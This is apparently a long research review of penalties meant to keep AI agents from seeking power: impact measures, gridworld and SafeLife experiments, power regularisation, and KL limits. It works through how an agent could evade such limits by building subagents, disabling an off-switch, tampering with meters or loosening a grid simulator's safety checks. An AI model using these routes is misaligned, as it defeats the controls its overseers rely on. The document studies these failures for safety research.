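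Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar comparison, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the unsafe behaviour 0. When an agent had to move a box out of its way, it scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility. A badly designed penalty can be worse than none, because in the sushi restaurant an agent scored 0.8 without a penalty and 0 with either penalty using the starting-state baseline.

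For each test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The experiments therefore show that a suitable strength existed, but not that designers could find it without a score that already includes the side effects they failed to think of.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test called SafeLife, in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An agent can walk around and create or destroy cells, and it can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, described impact measures as promising but said they needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has a billion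 billion pairs.

Attainable utility preservation needs only one value estimate for each auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary reward with no human meaning. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of what it saw. They trained a neural network to compress each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, and then trained on its task with the penalty.

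The task reward ignored green cells, so the researchers could measure side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without the penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
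| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the reward without the penalty | 39% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward. It could earn more because the unpenalized agent hadn't found the best policy, which real learning algorithms often fail to do. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction. They tuned their settings only on the first task and then used them on the others, so these results are stronger evidence than the gridworld results.

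A much simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the starting state, prevented side effects even better on the second and third tasks. But it lowered the task reward, and when new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned none.

It is unclear why agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards performed poorly. If preserving the ability to pursue many goals protects the true one, more auxiliary rewards should help. The agents were tested in the same worlds they had trained in, except in one set of runs where every episode took place in a new world. In those runs, a version of the penalty still reduced side effects without lowering the task reward. None of these worlds contained people or rival agents, so SafeLife provides evidence about avoiding damage but very little about an agent that could take power from someone else.

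### Penalizing only gains that serve the agent's own goal

Agents usually gain power to achieve their own goals, and auxiliary rewards measure this only indirectly. A very capable agent might find a way to become much better at its own goal while its auxiliary values stayed the same, for instance by building another agent. Turner later proposed removing the auxiliary rewards and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve the goal it already has:

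penalty = λ × max(V after the action − V after a no-op, 0) / (V now − Q(no-op))

V is the most reward the agent could still expect to earn on its own task. The formula leaves out whatever the action earns immediately, so the agent can collect rewards without penalty as long as V doesn't increase. It also ignores decreases in V, so the agent isn't penalised for finishing the task. The denominator is what the agent would lose by wasting one step.

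Suppose a paperclip machine that does nothing for one step can still make 100 paperclips before its deadline. It could make one paperclip now and 100 later, which carries no penalty. Or it could use its only chance to upgrade itself, making none now and 120 later. The upgrade improves its prospects by 20 over doing nothing, and wasting the step would also lose it 20, so the penalty is λ. The upgrade is therefore worth 120 − λ, while ordinary work is worth 101. The machine refuses the upgrade if λ is above 19.

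If the upgrade led to a million paperclips, λ would have to be close to a million, so the task still needs a ceiling. In Turner's off-switch test, the earlier version without a model disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the new version did so only up to 0.125. That is an improvement, but it was measured in one small gridworld.

The new version also loses some of the protection against side effects that the auxiliary rewards provided. Pouring solvent into a river doesn't increase the machine's ability to make paperclips, so it isn't penalised, and in SafeLife the machine would have no reason to spare the green patterns. The machine is penalised for repairing a worn part, however, because its prospects are better after the repair than after doing nothing, and the formula doesn't distinguish maintenance from expansion as a manager usually can.

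### Power over teammates

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalized a different kind of power in teams where one member's failure could ruin everyone's work. They define a teammate's power over an agent as the reward the agent would lose if the teammate spent a single step trying to hurt it. Each agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it.

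In the paper's simplest game, a risky move earns 3 points, but an opponent could cut this to 0. A safe move earns 2 points whatever the opponent does. The risky move scores 3 − 3λ and the safe one scores 2, so the agent plays safe when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis also trained pairs of agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where one cook makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup. Each cook has a private pot, and they share a closer one. The pair can make eight soups with only the private pots, or nine if one cook uses the shared pot. But the other cook can then spoil a soup by dropping the wrong ingredient into the shared pot. In a second version, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points.

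| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over one cook | Power over the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | With the penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive | Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | With the penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

With the direct penalty, the cooks in both kitchens gave up about a tenth of their task reward, and the power over each of them fell by roughly 60 per cent in the ordinary kitchen and by more than 99 per cent in the explosive one. Li and Dennis also tried replacing the penalty with occasional sabotage during training, which worked about as well in the ordinary kitchen. In the explosive kitchen, where sabotage occurred in only one step in 10,000, the cooks kept their full reward, but most of the danger remained.

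This penalty could backfire if a designer used it in an AI system that works with people. Anyone who can switch the system off can reduce its future reward to zero, which by this definition is a great deal of power over it. The system would then have a reason to disable the off-switch. To protect people, the designer would have to calculate what the system could take from them and subtract that from its reward, which requires some measure of what they want or can do.

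### Between idleness and takeover

A common objection to all these penalties is that a strong one leaves the agent idle and a weak one changes nothing. The experiments support the first claim. In SafeLife, agents worked well when λ rose to 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. A designer could start with a very strong penalty and weaken it until the agent does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million small reductions with no effect, the next one might take the agent straight from idleness to dangerous behaviour.

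Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, replied that four numbers are enough to set the penalty so that the agent chooses a reasonable plan on the first try. In a simple version of the argument, the agent scores each plan as its value minus λ times its impact. As λ falls, the agent stays idle until some plan's value exceeds its penalty, which happens first for the plan with the most value per unit of impact. In the table, a takeover is worth 1, the highest possible value, and the useful plan has an impact of 1.

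| Value of the useful plan | Impact of the takeover | Idle if λ is above | Useful plan if λ is between | Takeover if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.011 and 0.9 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.056 and 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 | Never | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Never | 0.95 |

In the top row, the highest safe λ is about 80 times the lowest, so a designer who halves λ at each attempt can't miss the safe range. In the third row, the useful plan achieves so little that the takeover yields more value per unit of impact, and lowering λ moves the agent directly from idleness to takeover. As with the fixed charge in the paperclip example, hard tasks are the most dangerous. The same jump occurs in the last row, where the measure assigns nearly the same impact to a takeover as to useful work.

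Armstrong and Levinstein think the last case could be common. The fact that an AI had done something might make the news and influence economic policy or later AI research, so even modest work could count as a large impact. They suggest exempting the effects people want from the penalty. For example, an AI could recommend one of a thousand stocks, with a stock chosen at random instead if the AI never ran. If the recommended stock does best, the AI compares that world with one where it never ran and the random choice happened to be the winner. It is then penalised for any other difference between the two worlds, but not for the effect of picking the winner.

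Another of their schemes concerns an asteroid heading for Earth. Saving the planet would have an enormous impact, so a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect the asteroid. The designers could instead ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one, and have each plan as if the other were switched off. Each AI then expects the laser to miss no matter what it answers, so it expects no large impact from giving the right coordinate, and the two answers together let the laser hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

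The cautious way to choose λ is to start with a strong penalty, but the training method that worked in SafeLife started with a weak one. Turner and colleagues raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that faces a strong penalty too early does nothing. A weak early penalty is harmless in a game, but a system capable of a takeover would spend its early training with almost no penalty, which the cautious method is meant to avoid.

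A designer could also rank objectives, as Benavoli and colleagues do when they put obedience first. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and earning a capped task reward. The low-impact objective extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything. But if avoiding even the smallest impact outranks the task, the agent will stay idle whenever idleness has the least impact. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its strength while the agents are in use.

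Turner's thesis says that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. The calculation in the table explains part of the difficulty. Lowering λ is safe only if *every* takeover plan has a large measured impact relative to its value, but the measures that penalise power are based only on what the agent itself can do.

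## Can an agent escape its limits by building another agent?

Penalties on power usually depend on what the agent itself can do, so they may not cover what it builds. In the example with 100 paperclips, a machine whose score falls by 0.10 for each extra unit of resources does best with none and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Suppose it can also write a program with the same goal but no penalty. The program acquires two units and raises the chance of success to 0.999, while the machine still holds none and so avoids the penalty. The machine gains by writing the program if doing so lowers its score by less than 0.099.

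The program is a subagent, a system that an agent builds or launches and that then acts on its own. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the earlier proposal for low-impact AI, listed other limits that an AI could get around with subagents. An AI with a fixed allowance of computer cycles can use a few of them to launch a copy with no such limit. An AI confined to a sealed computer can stay there and plan an unconfined copy. Even an AI motivated to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents too.

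### A detour around the red button

In 2020 Armstrong worked through a gridworld that shows how a subagent could get around a penalty on power. The agent earns a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a blue button, discounted by a factor of γ for each move before then. The agent's power is measured by how much auxiliary reward it could attain. This reward is 1 when any robot first reaches a red button, discounted in the same way, so an agent d moves away could attain γ^d. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it could attain more of the auxiliary reward than it could have by staying put.

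With γ at 0.95, the agent can attain about 0.66 at the start. A short corridor leads to the blue button but passes right beside the red one, where the agent could attain 0.95. If the penalty is heavy, the agent does better to take a winding corridor that stays at least eight moves from the red button. This route takes 28 moves, so the reward is worth only about 0.24.

Three robot parts lie next to the starting square, and the agent can assemble them into a subagent that walks down the short corridor in nine moves. If assembly takes five moves, the subagent reaches the blue button after 14 moves in total, and the reward is worth about 0.49. Building the subagent is better than taking the detour whenever assembly takes fewer than 19 moves.

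The subagent's walk incurs no penalty because the formula measures how soon the *agent* could get the red button pressed if it tried. The agent is still eight moves away, even when the subagent is right beside the button. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent ignores its orders, so it has to give up some control over what it builds. If the subagent would obey the order "go south", the agent could get the button pressed in one move and would incur the penalty.

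The order of construction matters too. If the agent could still reprogram a nearly finished robot, it might become better able to get the red button pressed. So it writes the program first, makes it hard to change, and attaches the legs last.

The argument assumes that the penalty refers only to the agent's own abilities and that the agent can build a capable machine from what it already has. The agent must also predict what the machine will do, and it must lose less by building the machine than by obeying the penalty. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent would not need the machine if it could persuade a person to do the job.

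### How free the subagent is

In this example, the penalty compares the agent's situation with one in which it had never acted, and that baseline still restricts the subagent somewhat. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so that any robot using the corridor must step on it. If the subagent were going to take the corridor, the agent could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so it would incur a penalty as soon as it switched the subagent on. To avoid this, the agent has to program the subagent to stay off the red button. This restriction is weaker than the original rule, which kept the agent from becoming *able* to press the button.

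The subagent can become much freer if the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Building the subagent could incur a penalty, but once it is running, the agent does nothing from then on. The two sides of the comparison are then identical, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

The agent can solve this problem by giving the subagent a conditional program. If the agent heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep its arrival time the same. If the agent does anything else, the subagent does whatever best serves the agent's real goal. The penalty formula assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward after its current action, so the calculation includes only the subagent's harmless behaviour. In reality the agent stands still, which leaves the subagent free to pursue the agent's real goal.

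In Turner's gridworld tests, the successful agent looked several steps ahead and assumed it would be idle. This makes it harder to escape the limits by building a subagent, because the agent really will be idle and the subagent can't behave one way in the calculation and another in reality. Armstrong concludes that the subagent is then never completely free.

Penalties for losing power work better if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. In another version of the gridworld, the agent is 15 moves from the red button and must give its own legs to the subagent. The agent can then no longer reach the button, so the value it can attain falls from about 0.46 to zero and it incurs a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys its orders, but then it would not have given up any power.

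| What the penalty measures | Compared with inaction at each step | Compared with inaction throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world itself | A subagent defeats it | It holds |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | A subagent defeats it | It holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | A subagent defeats it | A subagent mostly defeats it |

The top row includes Armstrong and Levinstein's list of billions of quantities, which describe the world without mentioning the agent, so it doesn't matter who changed them. The middle row includes relative reachability, which is less reassuring. Naiff and Goel note that a very powerful agent can have enormous effects and still be able to reach every state it could reach before.

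This leaves designers with an awkward choice. Turner's agent was able to pass all five tests because it compared each action with doing nothing at that step. If designers instead compare with doing nothing throughout, they restrict subagents more, but the agent will again rescue a vase and then return it to the conveyor belt to break.

With dozens of auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to keep the agent's prospects on all of them steady at once. Armstrong thinks a capable subagent could probably manage this, partly because it doesn't need to eliminate the penalty. Almost any useful plan will incur some penalty, so the subagent only has to keep the agent's penalty lower than it would be under the alternatives. An agent might build a subagent mainly to cancel small penalties it couldn't otherwise avoid.

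### A robot or a boulder

An obvious fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. To do that, a designer has to say what the subagent *could* do if it pursued the auxiliary reward. Armstrong imagines that the agent sends a boulder, instead of a robot, rolling down the short corridor. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button makes no sense. But a robot with a fixed program can't turn either, because the program determines its path just as momentum determines the boulder's. It is therefore hard to say why the robot counts as a subagent and the boulder doesn't.

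*The subagent problem is really hard* adds a company, an employee, an idea that spreads through the population, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be art or a slow computer. *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), also by Armstrong, tries to define a subagent by how much information it processes. In its example, a paperclip lies behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door seals the others. An announcement will reveal the right door while the agent is asleep, so the agent sends a robot. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. This difference shows that the second robot uses information to pursue a goal.

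But suppose a human guard stands in the robot's way. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while an unarmed robot has to negotiate, which takes far more information processing. By this measure, the better-armed robot is less of an agent. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea. Any flaw in the definition also gives the agent a reason to build the kind of subagent that the definition misses.

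Ownership is also unclear. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that makes petrol cars and subsidises a hobby club where people build engines for them. If someone presses the agent's stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent should also disband the club, or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

A designer could avoid these questions by penalising the agent whenever *anyone* becomes better able to earn the auxiliary reward. That would cover every subagent, but it would also give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming more capable.

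### When a maximiser is good enough

A satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets a set standard, may build an unlimited agent even though it has no penalty to avoid. Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If U is the score and E the expected value, then

E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U)

A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing the satisficer with a maximiser can't lower the expected score. If the satisficer could have met its standard by carrying out a complicated plan, it could also have met it by building a maximiser to do the work. That may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite or copy itself.

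This requires the maximiser to be at least as capable as the satisficer and to pursue exactly the same score. It also assumes that nobody treats a maximiser worse for being one. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition, so a satisficer might do better with modest requests. Even if the assumptions hold, the inequality shows only that building a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer. Whether the satisficer builds one depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

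In a few cases, a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to become a maximiser. Another reader imagined a satisficer on a game show, with a standard of at least nine paperclips on average. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer that decides one step at a time will take the nine, so it expects only 8.5, which is below its standard. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its standard only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, unless it can commit in advance to refusing the nine.

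The maximiser may also keep working after the satisficer has what it needs. The satisficer's standard applies to the expected score and does not require the maximiser to stop gathering resources. A designer could add a rule against launching maximisers, but the rule would need a definition of "subagent", and nobody has found one.

Quantilizers have some protection, because a quantilizer is at most a fixed number of times as likely as people in its position to launch an unlimited maximiser. But this protection weakens if launching agents becomes an ordinary part of people's work.

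### Helpers that outlast the deadline

An agent with a deadline benefits from a subagent only if the subagent helps in time. As with other ways of gaining power, a short horizon gives little protection if the agent can launch a subagent in one step.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of AI coding agents, found five that can already launch subagents. In one of these, Codex CLI, the language model decides when to start a subagent, what task to give it and when to collect the results. The surrounding program limits the number of generations of subagents, so the last generation can't launch any more. Because the program enforces this limit, it works whatever the model's objective is, but it covers only subagents that the model starts with the tools provided.

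The factory machine that counts only paperclips made before midnight on Friday has no reason to make its programs stop by then. If it launches a program on Monday to buy wire, it gains nothing by giving the program an end date. If leaving out the end date makes the program even slightly easier to write, the machine will leave it out, and the program may still be buying wire on Saturday.

A time-limited agent's behavior depends on how it reasons as well as what it values. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it causes. A causal agent that cares only about the present episode presses the button, because its choice can't change what happened in the last one.

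Another kind of agent might reason that the agent in the previous episode thinks as it does and so made the same choice. It then expects −9 if it presses, because it would have inherited the loss of 10, and 0 if it refrains. It therefore refrains, although its objective covers only this episode.

The post suggests giving agents a decision theory that rules out this second kind of reasoning and never leads them to switch to another decision theory or create agents that use one. According to the post, causal agents would switch, because agents that reason in the second way do better on many problems. But a time-limited agent has this motive only if rewriting itself brings a benefit before its deadline, so the post's argument is weakest for an agent that values only the current step.

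### Turner's reply and a one-step delay

Turner's later penalty applies when an agent becomes better able to reach its own goal, and it was partly an answer to the subagent problem. Turner argued that a subagent can't hide this kind of gain without destroying it. The penalty only subtracts from the agent's reward, so it can't raise the most the agent can earn. If a subagent keeps the agent from becoming better able to earn its ordinary reward, the agent seems to have no reason to build that subagent.

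Armstrong replied with a plan that relies on timing. Suppose again that the subagent takes five moves to build and nine to reach the blue button. It arrives after 14 moves if the agent keeps building, and after 15 if the agent pauses once. The reward is worth 0.49 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, so building without a pause counts as a gain over doing nothing.

To avoid this, the agent programs the subagent to waste one move if it is finished on time and none if it is a move late, so that it arrives after 15 moves either way. No step of building leaves the agent better off than pausing would, so the agent incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and still incurs no penalty. The trick takes one extra move. However, the plan must be slightly worse than the best one available, because Turner's design makes the agent do nothing if it would lose nothing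 by pausing.

Turner accepted that no other improvement to the penalty had solved this problem, but considered this only weak evidence that it couldn't be solved, since many earlier objections had led to better designs. Turner also basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can defeat these penalties if it can restrict its own future actions. In the gridworld, for example, if an agent could lock its legs so that it could only walk straight ahead, it would be unable to turn towards the red button and could then use the short corridor without building anything.

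### The risk of letting go

An agent that builds a subagent it can't control faces much the same problem as people who build AI. A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post pointed out that people are finding it very hard to create subagents that follow their wishes. An agent might decide not to build a subagent in case it turns out to have the wrong goal.

In the gridworld, the detour is worth 0.24 for certain, and the subagent is worth 0.49 if it works. If the agent gets no reward when the subagent fails, it should build one only when it is more than about 49 per cent sure it will work. If the detour took 16 moves instead of 28, it would be worth 0.44, and the agent would need to be about 90 per cent sure. An agent will therefore take a bigger risk to get around a penalty that interferes more with its task.

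Building another agent is less risky for an agent that can copy its own program and delete the penalty, because it already knows what the copy's goal will be. Developers can make this harder by keeping the program out of the agent's reach. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* suggests that society could also make sure that subagents with a built-in stop function always cost less to build than subagents without one.

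### Limits that cover what the agent creates

Some researchers have tried to write objectives whose limits carry over to any agent that the first agent builds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does this for corrigibility, which here means that an agent has no incentive to avoid changes to its goal that arrive through an approved channel. The agent can refuse any such change without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. If it accepts, it receives what its action would have been worth had it refused, plus a small bonus. For example, if an action is worth 50 with refusal and the bonus is 1, the agent receives 51 for taking the same action and accepting the change.

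To cover subagents and successors, Hudson lets the agent refuse changes on their behalf and penalises any action that creates an agent without the same property. The penalty is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst possible actions, so the agent never gains by breaking the rule. If actions are worth between 0 and 100, for example, the penalty must exceed 100. Hudson proves that an agent with this objective will create only agents that accept changes and pass the property on.

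The proof assumes a known list of actions that create agents without the property. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests that, for now, the list could consist only of training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. That would cover the most obvious case, but not an agent that hires a company or sends a boulder down a corridor. The theorem also covers only correction, not power, so a subagent that would accept every change to its goal could still gather a great deal of power before anyone asked for a change.

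Nayebi extends the guarantee for agents with ranked objectives to agents that create others, and proves an upper limit on the chance of any safety violation when the agent has learned each objective only approximately. Inspecting a subagent after someone has built it would be hard, because Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. A computer can efficiently decide whether this will happen within a fixed number of steps, so an inspector could hope to certify a subagent for a limited period, but not forever.

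### What nobody has tested

The evidence for the loophole is almost entirely theoretical. Armstrong designed both the gridworld and the subagent's program by hand, so the example shows that a way around the penalty exists, but not that a learning agent would find it. Turner's five gridworlds contained no parts the agent could use to build another agent. Hudson's experiments cover shutdown and goal changes, and none lets the agent create other agents.

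*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* comes closest to an experiment, with a toy simulation in which an agent can build a subagent that people can stop or one that they can't. The simulation tests whether the agent preserves people's ability to shut agents down, but it doesn't include a penalty on power. Nobody appears to have trained an agent under such a penalty in an environment where it could build another agent, then checked whether it did. This would be fairly easy to test with coding agents that can already launch subagents, for example by penalizing an agent for the computing time it uses itself but not for the time its subagents use.

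## What happens if the limit is specified wrongly or learned imperfectly?

If designers penalise an agent for its own computing time but not for the time its subagents use, they have misspecified the reward, because it differs from what they want. A limit can also fail when the reward is correct. Different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so an agent may learn an unintended goal that leads it to respect the limit throughout training but drop it in a new situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Designers can fix a misspecified reward by rewriting it, but rewriting can't fix goal misgeneralisation when the reward is already correct.

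### A charge with a gap

In the example with 100 paperclips, a penalty of 0.10 per unit of extra resources was enough to stop the machine from acquiring any. Suppose each unit can now be either money or computing power, which are equally useful, and the designer penalizes acquiring money but forgets computing power.

| What the agent acquires | Chance of success | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
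| Nothing | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| One unit of money | 0.990 | 0.10 | 0.890 |
| One unit of computing power | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Two units of computing power | 0.999 | 0 | **0.999** |

The agent expands exactly as it would with no charge, and raising the charge on money changes nothing. If it already held a unit of money, exchanging that unit for computing power would raise its score from 0.89 to 0.99. The charge therefore pushes the agent's power into forms the designer isn't monitoring. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result of this kind by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell: when resources are scarce and an objective covers only some of what people care about, optimising it can make the rest arbitrarily bad.

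Even a limit that lists every resource depends on measuring each one accurately. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low and learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent penalized for the computing power shown on a meter might likewise tamper with the meter.

Thorstad doubts that such errors will often be catastrophic. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. That seems right for many errors in what an agent promotes, but errors in a limit are more dangerous because an optimiser benefits from whatever the limit leaves out. Omitting one resource from the charge looked like a small mistake, but it restored the whole motive to expand.

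### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information a safe objective must contain. In their model, the designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and gives the agent a proxy for it. The designer must choose the proxy before finding out what the world will make possible. The agent then learns how the world works and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

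They compare the result with two reference levels. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from a plan that someone chooses while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best the designer can expect when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to those wishes. That robot might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so Marklund and colleagues take the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

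bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, b)

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that level. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied to two coins that land heads with probabilities V and b. D grows as b approaches zero, when good outcomes are rare. The other factor, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome to achieve if it tried. If that chance is one in a million, naming one good outcome is almost useless, and the designer needs a contingency plan that names roughly a million good outcomes.

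The bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, when V is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million. It rises to about 1.7 gigabytes when b and p are both one in a billion. Both amounts are much smaller than the text a large language model trains on, although only part of that text contains information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the complete record of everything the agent will observe, so one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that nobody could specify a safe objective depends on that estimate.

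It also depends on how far the agent can generalise. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one future is good learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second version sorts outcomes into groups that share a reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. At least one outcome in a broad group such as "100 paperclips exist and little else has changed" seems attainable in almost any world. With p close to 1, the bound in the example above would fall from 14 billion bits to 14 bits. A low bound doesn't prove that the task is easy, and researchers working on impact measures have long struggled to define "little else has changed".

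The theorem covers any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, including a capped one. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent can fully meet a target of zero outages, but most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so it loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Caps also create ties between different ways of earning the maximum reward. The model breaks ties in an arbitrary fixed order, so the agent has no particular tendency to choose the least disruptive one.

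Whether the theorem covers a penalty depends on the baseline. It covers penalties for departing from a list of readings that the designer fixed in advance, but not penalties that compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, because that comparison uses facts about the world that the designer didn't have to supply. An inaction baseline therefore has the advantage that the designer can point to a safe outcome without describing it, though the measure of distance from that outcome can still have gaps. The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating people.

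Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about agents that optimise less. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation pressure does better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. A suitable degree exists, but the designer would still have to find it, just as they would have to find the right strength for an impact penalty. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. They leave open whether the result applies to systems that developers train and then freeze, which may not be maximising anything once they are in use.

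### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Developers of language models commonly limit optimisation by keeping a model close to a "base policy", usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the same KL divergence, which here is how much evidence the agent's actions give, on average, that they came from the agent rather than the base policy. If the agent might do something that the base policy never would, the distance is infinite. This seems like an excellent safeguard when the base policy is the behaviour of a person everyone trusts.

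But developers have only a model that has learned to predict the person, and a good predictor doesn't rule out actions just because it has never seen them. Suppose the staff of the paperclip factory would never seize another factory, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 22,000. An agent that seizes factories every time is then infinitely far from the staff's policy, but only 10 nats from the model's. A nat is a unit of information, and a limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ under the base policy. A quantilizer built on the same model with q = 0.01 would be safer here, because it would seize factories at most one time in 220.

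Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists however much the model learns about the staff. An ideal predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and gives shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis is that the staff will go on acting as they always have, and another is that they will do so only until some unprecedented event, then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all the evidence equally well. If the second hypothesis takes a program 20 bits longer, it still has about a millionth of the weight of the first after decades of observations. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximising reward while departing from the predictor by a total of only about 14 nats. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues show that their number falls extremely slowly.

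No real computer could run this ideal predictor, so they looked for the same pattern in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The open model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. The first few silences used much of the budget, but they made further silence likely under the base model, so continuing used little more. In longer conversations, the agent was silent a larger share of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose the base model's conversations over the agent's in about 89 per cent of comparisons, and in 85 per cent when the budget was 10 nats.

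A silent teacher isn't seeking power, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. The experiment therefore supports only the part of the theory that holds that an agent can turn behaviour that is unlikely under its base model into a fixed habit, and that a limit on the total distance doesn't prevent this.

The result is different when developers subtract the KL divergence from the reward instead of setting a budget. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy for this case. It multiplies each output's original probability by e to the power of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one output has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 20, and every other output has a reward of zero, the policy will produce that output more than 99 per cent of the time. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no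 output can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as before. If the penalty is a tenth as strong, that limit rises to about 22,000 times. Capping the reward therefore helps with this kind of penalty, as it did with impact penalties, although the limit is still relative to the model's estimate of how people behave, not to their real behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gets 0. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to this policy stays at least as close to the person's. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy efficiently. Stopping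 to ask also makes the agent less useful, though in theory it asks less and less often.

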